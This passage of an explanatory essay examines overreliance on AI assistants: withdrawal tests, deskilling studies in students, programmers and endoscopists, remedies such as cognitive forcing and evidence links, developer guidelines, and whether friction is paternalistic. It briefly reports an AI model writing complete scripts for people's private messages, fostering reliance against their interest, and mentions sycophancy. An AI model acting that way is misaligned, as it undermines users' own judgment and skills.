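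The results also bear on Koch's idea that people's view of their own ability rises with the quality of their output. Estimates did rise with output in Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment, but participants were estimating how many answers they had got right *with ChatGPT*, so their estimates should have risen. In the first experiment, participants' estimates of their unaided ability stayed the same. This is much better evidence that people come to believe "the system can do this" than that they come to believe "I can now do this", at least after a single session. The analyst may still come to believe the second over months, as colleagues praise her memos.

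Overestimating one's own ability doesn't always lead to overreliance. In a logical reasoning experiment with 249 people, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. An analyst who overestimates how well she reads contracts may reject a chatbot's correct answers. She is more likely to over-rely if she forwards its answers because she thinks she would have noticed any mistake.

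### Predict, test and compare

A manager can find out which of these beliefs his staff hold with two short tests:

1. Prepare two sets of 20 questions of similar difficulty, drawn from the staff's real work, with known answers.
2. Ask each person to predict their score with the AI and their score without it.
3. Have them answer one set with the AI and the other without, choosing at random which set and which condition comes first.
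4. Compare each prediction with the score.

The same numbers show whether someone misjudges the AI's help:

error about help = (predicted score with AI − predicted score without) − (actual score with AI − actual score without).

Suppose the analyst and two colleagues, Ben and Carla, all predict 18 right answers with the chatbot.

| | Analyst | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot: predicted, scored | 18, 17 | 18, 13 | 18, 17 |
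| Without it: predicted, scored | 15, 9 | 9, 9 | 6, 11 |
| Help from the chatbot: predicted, actual | 3, 8 | 9, 4 | 12, 6 |
| Error about help | −5 | +5 | +6 |

The analyst is nearly right about how well she works with the chatbot but badly overestimates what she can do alone, so she underestimates how much it helps. Ben knows his own ability but expects too much of the chatbot. Carla also overestimates the chatbot's help, but because she underestimates what she can do alone, and she may hand over work she could do herself. A manager who asked only how much the chatbot helped would miss this difference between Ben and Carla.

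These tests don't cover the belief "I could still check this". To test it, the manager can plant errors in the chatbot's answers, as the colleague did in the agent's table, and ask each person beforehand what share they expect to catch. He should also count the correct answers they reject, as before.

With only 20 questions, luck affects the score. Someone who would get 45% right in the long run will usually score between 5 and 13, so the analyst's error of six questions is probably real, but an error of two or three could easily be luck. Averages over a team are more reliable.

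In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, people without AI overestimated their scores by nearly four questions out of 20. So before he blames the chatbot, the manager should also give the unaided test to some similar staff who don't use it. If they also predict 15 and score 9, the analyst's false belief probably didn't come from using the chatbot.

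## Remove the AI and test what the user can still do

Staff who don't use the chatbot give the manager only a rough comparison, because some may avoid it for the very reason that they read contracts well. If they answer 12 of the 20 questions correctly on their own and the analyst answers 9, he can't tell whether the chatbot weakened her reading or whether weaker readers were more likely to start using it. To find out, he would have to choose at random who gets the chatbot.

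In a *withdrawal test*, researchers test all participants without AI, give a randomly chosen half access to it for a while, then take it away and test everyone again. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference between them at the end is probably due to the AI. Some researchers leave out the first test, but then they can't tell whether the people who had AI got worse or only improved less.

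### Three reasons for a low score

People who had the AI may score lower because they never learned the skill, have lost it, or no longer try as hard. The invented results below, for a 20-question test, show how to tell these causes apart.

| What happened | Both groups, before | Never had AI, after | Had AI, after | Questions the AI group tried at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill never learned | 4 | 14 | 8 | 20 |
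| Skill lost | 16 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Less willing to try | 16 | 16 | 12 | 15 |

In the first row, beginners who had the AI still doubled their score, but they would probably have reached 14 without it. In the other two rows, experienced people's scores drop from 16 to 12. But the people in the last row correctly answered 12 of the 15 questions they tried, the same 80% success rate as before. They may have skipped the questions they found hardest, so a careful researcher would also pay for right answers and see whether the score recovers.

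### Skills that people never learn

The best-known withdrawal test took place at a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand mathematics students. Some practised with a version of GPT-4 that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version with instructions meant to protect learning, and some without AI. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version as a tutor that probed what students knew and filled the gaps instead of giving them the answers.

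Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, according to the abstract as quoted in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. When they later took an exam without it, they did 17% worse. These are relative differences, so if students who never had AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, those who had practised with the chatbot would have averaged about 50. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127%, and Cash and colleagues report that its users did no worse in the exam than students without AI.

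In the exam, the AI group without safeguards did worse than students who had practised without AI, and the group with safeguards did about the same as those students. The safeguards seem to have prevented the harm, but the large gain in practice did not improve what students could do alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have expected both AI groups to do well in the exam.

Programmers learning on the job showed a similar pattern. In an Anthropic experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and those who'd had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (*p* = .010). The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27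 is about 15%. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. Checking AI-written code takes the same skill, so the assistant seems to have weakened the skill people count on when they believe they could still check its work.

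Much may depend on how people use the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six groups. Three groups, with 12 people in total, relied on the assistant to write or repair their code and averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. The other three, also with 12 people, asked for explanations or asked about concepts, and averaged between 65% and 86%. These figures imply an average of about 51% with the assistant, and so about 66% without it. The people who asked for explanations therefore did about as well as those who had no AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, no group had more than seven members, and better programmers may have asked better questions.

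Any withdrawal test also has to keep participants from using AI when they are told not to, which proved difficult in this experiment. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. If people in the comparison group secretly use AI, the two groups become more alike. If anyone uses it in the final test, their score no longer measures what they can do alone.

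Some evidence comes from other subjects. Cash and colleagues describe research by Melumad and Yun in which people learned about a topic from either Google or an AI system, then gave advice on it without any technology. The AI group spent less time learning, learned less and gave less helpful advice. In *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, Dolan (2026) adds that the difference appeared even when both groups received the same facts. He also reports a trial by Barcaui in which students who had researched a presentation with a chatbot remembered less about the topic 45 days later than students who had used traditional methods. The delay makes this result better evidence of a lasting effect than a same-day test would be.

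The results are harder to interpret when people choose whether to ask for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, but they may have asked because they were struggling.

None of this shows how much people outside experiments are failing to learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies can measure what people learn but are too small to cover everyday use, while records of everyday use cover millions of people but don't show what they can do without AI. The paper says explicitly that it is not claiming current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

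### A skill that doctors may have lost

To test whether AI makes people lose a skill, researchers need participants who already have it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen. It was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

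In unaided examinations, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and 22.4% of the time (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

This was not a full withdrawal test, because every doctor got the AI at about the same time, leaving no comparison group without it. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the association with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The doctors also seem to have been much busier, and a doctor in a hurry may miss more. The data include 1,382 examinations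 after the AI arrived (with and without it), compared with 795 before. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

Even if it did, the doctors may not have lost a skill. People with decades of practice probably wouldn't forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system's marks and searched less actively when it was off. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such a system. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but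 a doctor could probably break this habit more quickly than she could relearn a skill.

Pedersen and colleagues also ran their own trial and found no such decline. In Norway, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before, during and after their use of a detection system. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the system | Afterwards |
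|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The two studies may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a decline may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination after the AI arrived as before (0.063 and 0.062), so any extra growths they missed may have been mostly less dangerous. The Norwegian result is also imprecise, and for experienced doctors it is compatible with a drop from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had many months to improve, which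 could have hidden a loss.

The evidence that AI makes experts worse is much weaker than the evidence that it can keep beginners from learning. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the research on clinical reasoning for direct evidence of lost skills and found only the Polish study.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to separate ability from willingness by giving people a button to skip a problem. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments and analysed data from 1,058. People worked on fractions in two experiments and answered reading comprehension questions in the third. Some had a GPT-5 assistant beside the problems. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had each solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant,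 and everyone worked on the same three problems alone.

| Experiment | Solved: had AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who'd had access to AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, but in the second experiment that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = .239).

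The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

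Skipping explains only part of the gap, and wrong answers explain the rest. In the second experiment, people who'd had AI solved 79% of the problems they tried (71 out of 90), compared with 83% (77 out of 93) for people who hadn't. If people had done as well on the problems they skipped as on the ones they tried, skipping would account for a little under half of the 6 points. The same calculation gives a similar share in the other two experiments.

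The people who copied answers probably missed a warm-up that the others got from working through a dozen problems. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. Losing the assistant without much notice may also have annoyed them, and they had little reason to persist because the pay was the same for right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work starts to feel slow. That would be more worrying, because each use would make the next one more tempting. But they tested people immediately after removing the AI, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

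In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints or clarification. Copying answers may have caused the difference, but people had chosen how to use the AI. Those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had it, although neither group had used any AI. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined from the start, in ways that three easy screening questions didn't detect.

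### Brain activity and basic abilities

New Scientist reports research in which over-reliance on AI tools during learning reduced brain connectivity. The best-known study of AI's effects on the brain is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Only 18 took part in the last session, in which those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it.

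With so few people, the result could easily change in a larger study, and it is also hard to interpret. Someone who lets a chatbot write her essay does less of the work, so we would expect less brain activity. If her brain is also less active when she writes without the chatbot, she may be less able to write, or she may be making less effort or finding the task easier. To learn whether she writes worse essays, researchers have to compare her essays with those of people who never used the chatbot.

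Cash and colleagues think that handing practice over to AI will "almost certainly" interfere with learning skills such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, and may cause people to lose skills they already have. But they doubt that AI will damage the basic abilities on which many skills depend, such as working memory and selective attention, because these are hard to change. For example, people who train on memory exercises get better at those exercises but at little else.

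This argument is indirect, since an ability that exercise doesn't improve might still suffer from neglect. Cash and colleagues note that schooling seems to raise basic abilities a little, and they leave open what decades of AI use, or use in early childhood, might do. Their three-page article is not a systematic review, so their conclusion is a reasonable expectation for now. If they are right, two years of using the chatbot may make the analyst worse at reading contracts but won't weaken her concentration.

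### When a lost skill leads to overreliance

A withdrawal test can show that people have lost a skill, but not that they have over-relied. For example, a driver who keeps a road atlas in the boot has knowingly given up learning routes, and nobody depends on her to know them. Losing a skill leads to overreliance when the person or an institution still counts on that skill.

This can happen to a doctor even while results improve. Imagine a hospital where a detection system marks 90 of every 100 adenomas and an endoscopist is meant to catch what it misses. When the hospital bought the system, she would have spotted six of the other ten, leaving four undetected. After two years of waiting for the system's marks, she spots only two, leaving eight. Her patients are still much better off than when she worked alone and missed 25. But the hospital still thinks only four go undetected, and it may have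 used that number to decide how long patients can safely wait for their next examination.

The hospital could correct its mistake without restoring her skill. If it learned that eight adenomas go undetected and called patients back sooner, it would no longer be relying on an ability she lacks. It would still need a plan for days when the system breaks down, because nothing would then make up for the adenomas she no longer sees. If she knows that she has got worse, only the hospital holds the false belief.

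Employers can make the same mistake about programmers. Anthropic says people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work. A firm that has junior programmers review AI-written code relies on their ability to find errors, the skill in which Shen and Tamkin's participants fell furthest behind.

A student who lets a chatbot do her algebra homework may have no skill to lose, but other people may still count on her knowing algebra, such as a teacher who moves on to the next topic or a university that reads her grades. Liu and colleagues say that students who don't understand fractions can't go on to algebra, even though a calculator can handle fractions. If the student gets 90% on her homework and takes it as proof that she can do algebra, she is crediting herself with the chatbot's ability. If she knows she hasn't learned it and plans to before the exam, she holds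 no false belief, though she may be taking a risk.

Exams and competitions without AI can expose the false belief early. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no enforced restriction on AI. Among most users, signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement, but this was not the case for those on the rosters of two major programming competitions. Since those competitions forbid AI, the paper suggests that they admit people who use it to support their practice and keep out those who use it as a substitute. These are only associations, and strong programmers may get more out of any tool.

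Tax software shows how little of a skill a person may need to keep. Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software freed professionals from calculation, though people remained liable for errors in the result. A woman who has used tax software for ten years may no longer be able to calculate her own tax. That is hardly overreliance, because the software does the sums reliably and neither she nor the tax office expects her to do them herself.

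She is still responsible for what she enters. Suppose she makes a taxable profit of £9,000 from letting a flat and doesn't declare it because she has forgotten that rent counts as income. At a tax rate of 40%, her bill is £3,600 too low, although the software got every sum right. If she assumes she would notice such a mistake because she used to fill in the forms by hand, she is relying on knowledge she has lost. If she realises she no longer knows the rules, she can ask an accountant what to declare and leave the arithmetic to the software.

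## Choose a remedy and check that it works

A remedy has to correct the false belief the person holds, and each of the three false beliefs needs a different remedy. For example, a warning that tax software makes mistakes wouldn't help the woman who forgot to declare her rent.

| False belief | What to try | What to measure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "The system can do this" | Show how uncertain the answer is, or make it cheap to check against the evidence | How often the user accepts right answers and wrong ones |
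| "I can now do this" | Ask the user to answer, predict or explain for herself | How close her predicted score without AI is to her real one |
| "I could still check this or do it alone" | Regular practice without AI, and a checking duty with time to carry it out | The share of planted errors she catches |

### When fewer accepted errors is no success

Suppose the analyst gets 100 answers from a chatbot, 80 right and 20 wrong. When she rejects an answer, she reads the contract herself and is right half the time. Her employer tries two remedies: a general warning beside every answer, and a link to the clause the answer depends on.

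| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 20 | 72 + 7 = 79 |
| Warning | 56 of 80 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 | 56 + 17 = 73 |
| Link to the clause | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 | 72 + 9 = 81 |

Both remedies cut the number of wrong answers she accepts from 14 to 10. But the warning only makes her less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, and she ends up with six fewer right answers than before. With these numbers, an equal fall in the rates at which she accepts right and wrong answers would help only if the chatbot were wrong more than half the time.

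The same caution applies where nobody can score the answers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports lower reliance, but that alone can't show whether writers rejected poor suggestions or good ones.

### Correcting a belief about the system

In many experiments, people caught no more of an AI's errors when it gave reasons for its answers, though designers had long hoped they would. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that using the explanations had been as much work as doing the task. They tested this with mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through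 a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the highlighted route followed fewer wrong answers. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation, presumably because it took so long to trace. In another version, which only 15 people tried, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed a wrong answer. A larger bonus for right answers also reduced overreliance.

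In the checking rule's terms, a highlighted route reduces the effort of a check (*c*) and raises the chance of catching an error (*d*). But the explanations in these experiments always exposed the AI's mistake. A chatbot that misreads a contract may explain its misreading persuasively, with nothing to mark the error. For the analyst, a link to the exact clause probably works more like the highlighted route than a paragraph of reasoning does.

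In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage, and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

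They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they could tell right from wrong verdicts to a useful degree. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The gap between the two rates was 39 points with explanations of uncertainty, 37 with explanations of the verdict and 37 with neither.

Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI's output. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't measure how much the documents helped. Participants also knew they were assessing the AI and had been instructed to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Outside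 an experiment, they would have to judge the reliability of sources themselves, and some participants took the mere presence of statistics as a sign of quality.

The explanations may also have replaced some of the checking they were meant to support. Among people who got none, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Less checking did no measurable harm here, but it might with a system whose explanations are more persuasive.

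Statements of uncertainty have a similar weakness. In the same experiment, people used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had made certainty unrelated to accuracy. Before a company displays a confidence figure, it should check whether answers marked 90% are right about nine times in ten on its own work.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three changes to a language model's answers on two sets of difficult questions. A permanent disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on one set, from the Law School Admission Test, without significantly slowing people down. Highlighting uncertain words and withholding the direct answer both reduced overreliance, but they took people more time and didn't improve appropriate reliance overall.

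The disclaimer's success may not last. When every answer has a warning, the analyst can't tell which ones to doubt. If five answers in 100 are wrong, 95 of every 100 warnings waste her time, and she will soon stop reading them. Suppose a better system marked three of the five wrong answers and only ten of the 95 right ones. Then 3 of the 13 marked answers, or 23%, would be wrong, which might be enough to keep her attention. Two of the 87 unmarked answers would also be wrong, so she could worry less about those but couldn't assume they were all correct.

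A remedy that suits the public may also be wrong for professionals. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with ordinary online participants on decisions about tutoring. On questions the AI got right, tutors made more mistakes than the other participants when shown the AI's label alone, highlighted text, or highlights with reasons. The two groups did not differ significantly when shown written reasons alone. A warning aimed at novices could make experts' decisions worse if the experts already reject too much good advice.

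### Answering or explaining first

A user who mistakes the chatbot's ability for her own needs evidence of what she can do without it. One way to provide it is a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs and analysed results from 199 people. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut its carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. One forcing design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the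 suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut overreliance by a quarter, but people did no better overall. They gained 19 points on the questions the AI got wrong. On those it got right, the averages imply that they lost about 5 points, choosing the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% with plain explanations. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. People did get better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, which would have raised their scores if the AI had been wrong more often.

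Even with forcing, people who used the AI were right much less often than people without it on questions the AI got wrong. The benefit of forcing also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. On these questions, their rate of fully correct choices rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. People also tended to do worst on these questions when they most liked and trusted the system, so a customer survey would be a poor way to choose between designs.

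These figures measure how often people accepted the AI's answers, not what they believed about their own ability. Keeping a record of their first answers can help people judge that too. An analyst who writes down her own reading of 20 contracts before opening the chatbot's can later count how many she got right on her own.

Later work has moved from single answers to longer documents. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered quiz questions about the plan's assumptions, a second had to imagine how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

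People who got the quiz missed significantly fewer errors than people who got the what-if question, but not significantly fewer than people who got no prompt. The comparison with no prompt is the one that matters to anyone deciding whether to add a prompt. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to show that the quiz made feedback *less* accurate than no prompt did. But it also reverses the order of all four groups and makes the tasks with errors look easier than those without, though the simple averages show the opposite. A likely explanation is that the analysis predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case it would favour the quiz. Until somebody settles this, the experiment is weak support for either view. Participants found the combination of both prompts the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce errors.

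Prompts can also ask for an explanation afterwards. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, built a system called Deep3 and tested it with 85 students and recent graduates. They compared an ordinary chatbot with three alternatives:

- *Future-self explanations*: the chatbot answered, then asked students to explain in their own words what they had understood, and corrected them.
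- *Contrastive learning*: it offered counterarguments and questions about plausible mistakes.
- *Guided hints*: it held back the solution and nudged students towards the next step.

Students used one version to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding out of 5 and answered a question that a researcher graded.

On the concept, students with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain it back rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. If ratings and scores are converted to percentages of their maximums, the gap between them was roughly 30 points with the ordinary chatbot and 8 with explaining back. Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining back brought perceived and actual understanding closest together. But this conclusion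 rests on group averages, and a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean that a student expects to score 80%. The difference in scores was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = .073).

Students given guided hints learned the most, at least on the puzzle, where they clearly outscored the ordinary chatbot's users (*p* = .002). They had no clear lead on the concept. The three alternative versions also gave shorter replies and offered quizzes and summaries, so the hints may not explain the whole gain. Students answered the graded questions right after the session, so we don't know how they would have done a week later. They also readily avoided friction when they could. Students with the contrastive version saw about 2.5 quizzes per task and answered fewer than one.

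Explaining back would suit the analyst who agreed to discuss termination rights with the supplier. If she tried to explain the clause to a colleague on the morning of the meeting, without the chatbot, she would find the gaps in her understanding before the supplier noticed them.

### Keeping the ability to check

The obvious way to stay able to check an AI's work is to keep practising. If the analyst has to check every contract anyway, reading one in ten before she looks at the chatbot's answer adds little work. If this practice keeps her catching nine errors in ten, her checks at £40 would be as good as the lawyer's at £150.

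We don't know how much practice is enough. The Polish endoscopists still did some examinations without AI, but their unaided detection rate fell. For people who are still learning, how the AI helps may matter more than how often they work without it. The tutor that Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish students, for example, seems to have avoided the harm the ordinary chatbot did.

Reviewers also have to be able to do the checking they are assigned. An employer who says that staff review every AI answer, but gives them two minutes for an hour's reading, creates another false belief, that the answers have been properly checked. A reviewer needs time, the authority to reject an answer, and some way to find out what she missed. The employer can plant errors and tell her which ones she missed, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Feedback of this kind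 probably helps, since Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they had both feedback and payment.

Training is a riskier remedy, because it can raise confidence more than skill. Suppose staff expect to catch 50% of planted errors before a workshop but catch 40%, and afterwards expect to catch 80% but catch 45%. They will say that the workshop was useful, but they now overestimate themselves by 35 points instead of 10. If their employer then drops the lawyer's review, more errors will get through than before. Greater confidence also doesn't show that people chose well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people's confidence generally rose more when they had made the wrong decision about whether to follow the AI.

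Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make sure that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, understand a system's limits, and disregard or override its output. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

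The reference to automation bias is welcome but easy to satisfy on paper. An employee who can define the term may still miss four errors in five, so an organisation will have to test its overseers to find out whether they can catch errors.

### What developers ask of their models

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that developers and deployers of language models should make measuring and reducing overreliance a central concern. Two large developers have included related aims in public documents describing how their models should behave.

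Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help with learning. The constitution also says that Claude should encourage independent thinking, but that people may depend on sources they can't check, as they depend on a good doctor or encyclopedia, provided their trust responds to how reliable the source is. This is close to Hardwig and Goldman's standard for trusting experts.

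Under OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec, models should express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does, avoid sycophancy, and support people's ties with others instead of fostering isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The instruction to express uncertainty addresses the belief that "the system can do this", while the one about ties with others is mostly about attachment.

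These documents state what developers intend, but a model may not follow them, and even if it does, users may not respond as the developer hopes. Sharma and colleagues found Claude writing complete scripts for people's private messages in December 2025, a month before Anthropic published its constitution. Only repeating their study with newer models could show whether anything has changed.

In 2025 OpenAI also added a study mode to ChatGPT, Anthropic a learning mode to Claude and Google a guided learning mode to Gemini. All three use questions and step-by-step help to get students to work towards an answer themselves. Deep3's guided hints and the Turkish tutor worked in a similar way, which is some reason to expect these modes to help. But students in those experiments couldn't switch to an ordinary chatbot mid-problem, whereas students using these modes can turn them off or open another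 window. A fair trial would be a withdrawal test that compared one of these modes with an ordinary chatbot and let both groups behave as they normally would.

Benchmarks can at least show what a model tends to write. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon et al., 2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. It checks, for example, whether a model encourages learning, corrects false information, asks for clarification and leaves important decisions to the user. The models it tested showed low to moderate support overall, with large differences between developers and between behaviors.

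Language models wrote the benchmark's test messages and graded the replies, so the benchmark is cheap to repeat but doesn't measure how users respond. Suppose a new model suggests "Try the first step yourself" in 90% of suitable cases, up from 40%. If nine in ten students reply "just tell me" and the model then gives them the answer, hardly any students will learn more, even though the benchmark score has more than doubled.

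### Is it paternalistic?

Many adults will resent a chatbot that makes them wait, explain themselves or take a quiz. They may reasonably say that what they delegate is their own business. The bookkeeper with $500 at stake was best off accepting the chatbot's answers unchecked if she was bad at catching its errors, and a compulsory 30-second pause on each of 1,000 invoices would add more than eight hours to her work. A designer can't see whether she is overreliant or has worked out that checking isn't worthwhile. It also isn't obvious that a software company should decide which skills its customers ought to keep.

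John Stuart Mill opposed interfering with people for their own good, but he made an exception in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Overreliance as a false transfer is similar to this case. The analyst doesn't want to send her manager a wrong answer, so correcting her belief helps her do what she already meant to do.

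But Mill allowed force only because there was no time for a warning, and a chatbot's user nearly always has time to read one. If she knows the error rate and still prefers to accept the answer, Mill's bridge argument gives no reason to stop her. It is therefore a much better argument for telling people how often a system is wrong, and how many of its errors they catch, than for making them wait.

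Another reply is that no design is neutral. A product that gives a finished answer in two seconds also steers people, and its maker may profit when they come back. That is a good reason to question the default, but a slower default wouldn't necessarily be better. The evidence for friction is mixed, so a company that adds it should have to show that its users get better results, not merely that they rely on the product less.

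Forcing a remedy on someone is easier to defend when their mistakes would harm other people. Patients haven't agreed to let an endoscopist lose the skill that their safety depends on, so the hospital may fairly require the doctor to practise without AI, whether or not the doctor enjoys it. The same rule would be much harder to justify for someone who uses a chatbot to plan their own holiday.

Sometimes the user wants to be constrained. A student may turn on study mode on Sunday because she wants to learn algebra, then demand the answer on Thursday night with homework due the next morning. Refusing would respect her earlier wish but override her current one. A reasonable compromise is to let her decide on Sunday how hard the mode should be to switch off. She would then be bound by her own rule rather than the company's, and she could change it the following Sunday.
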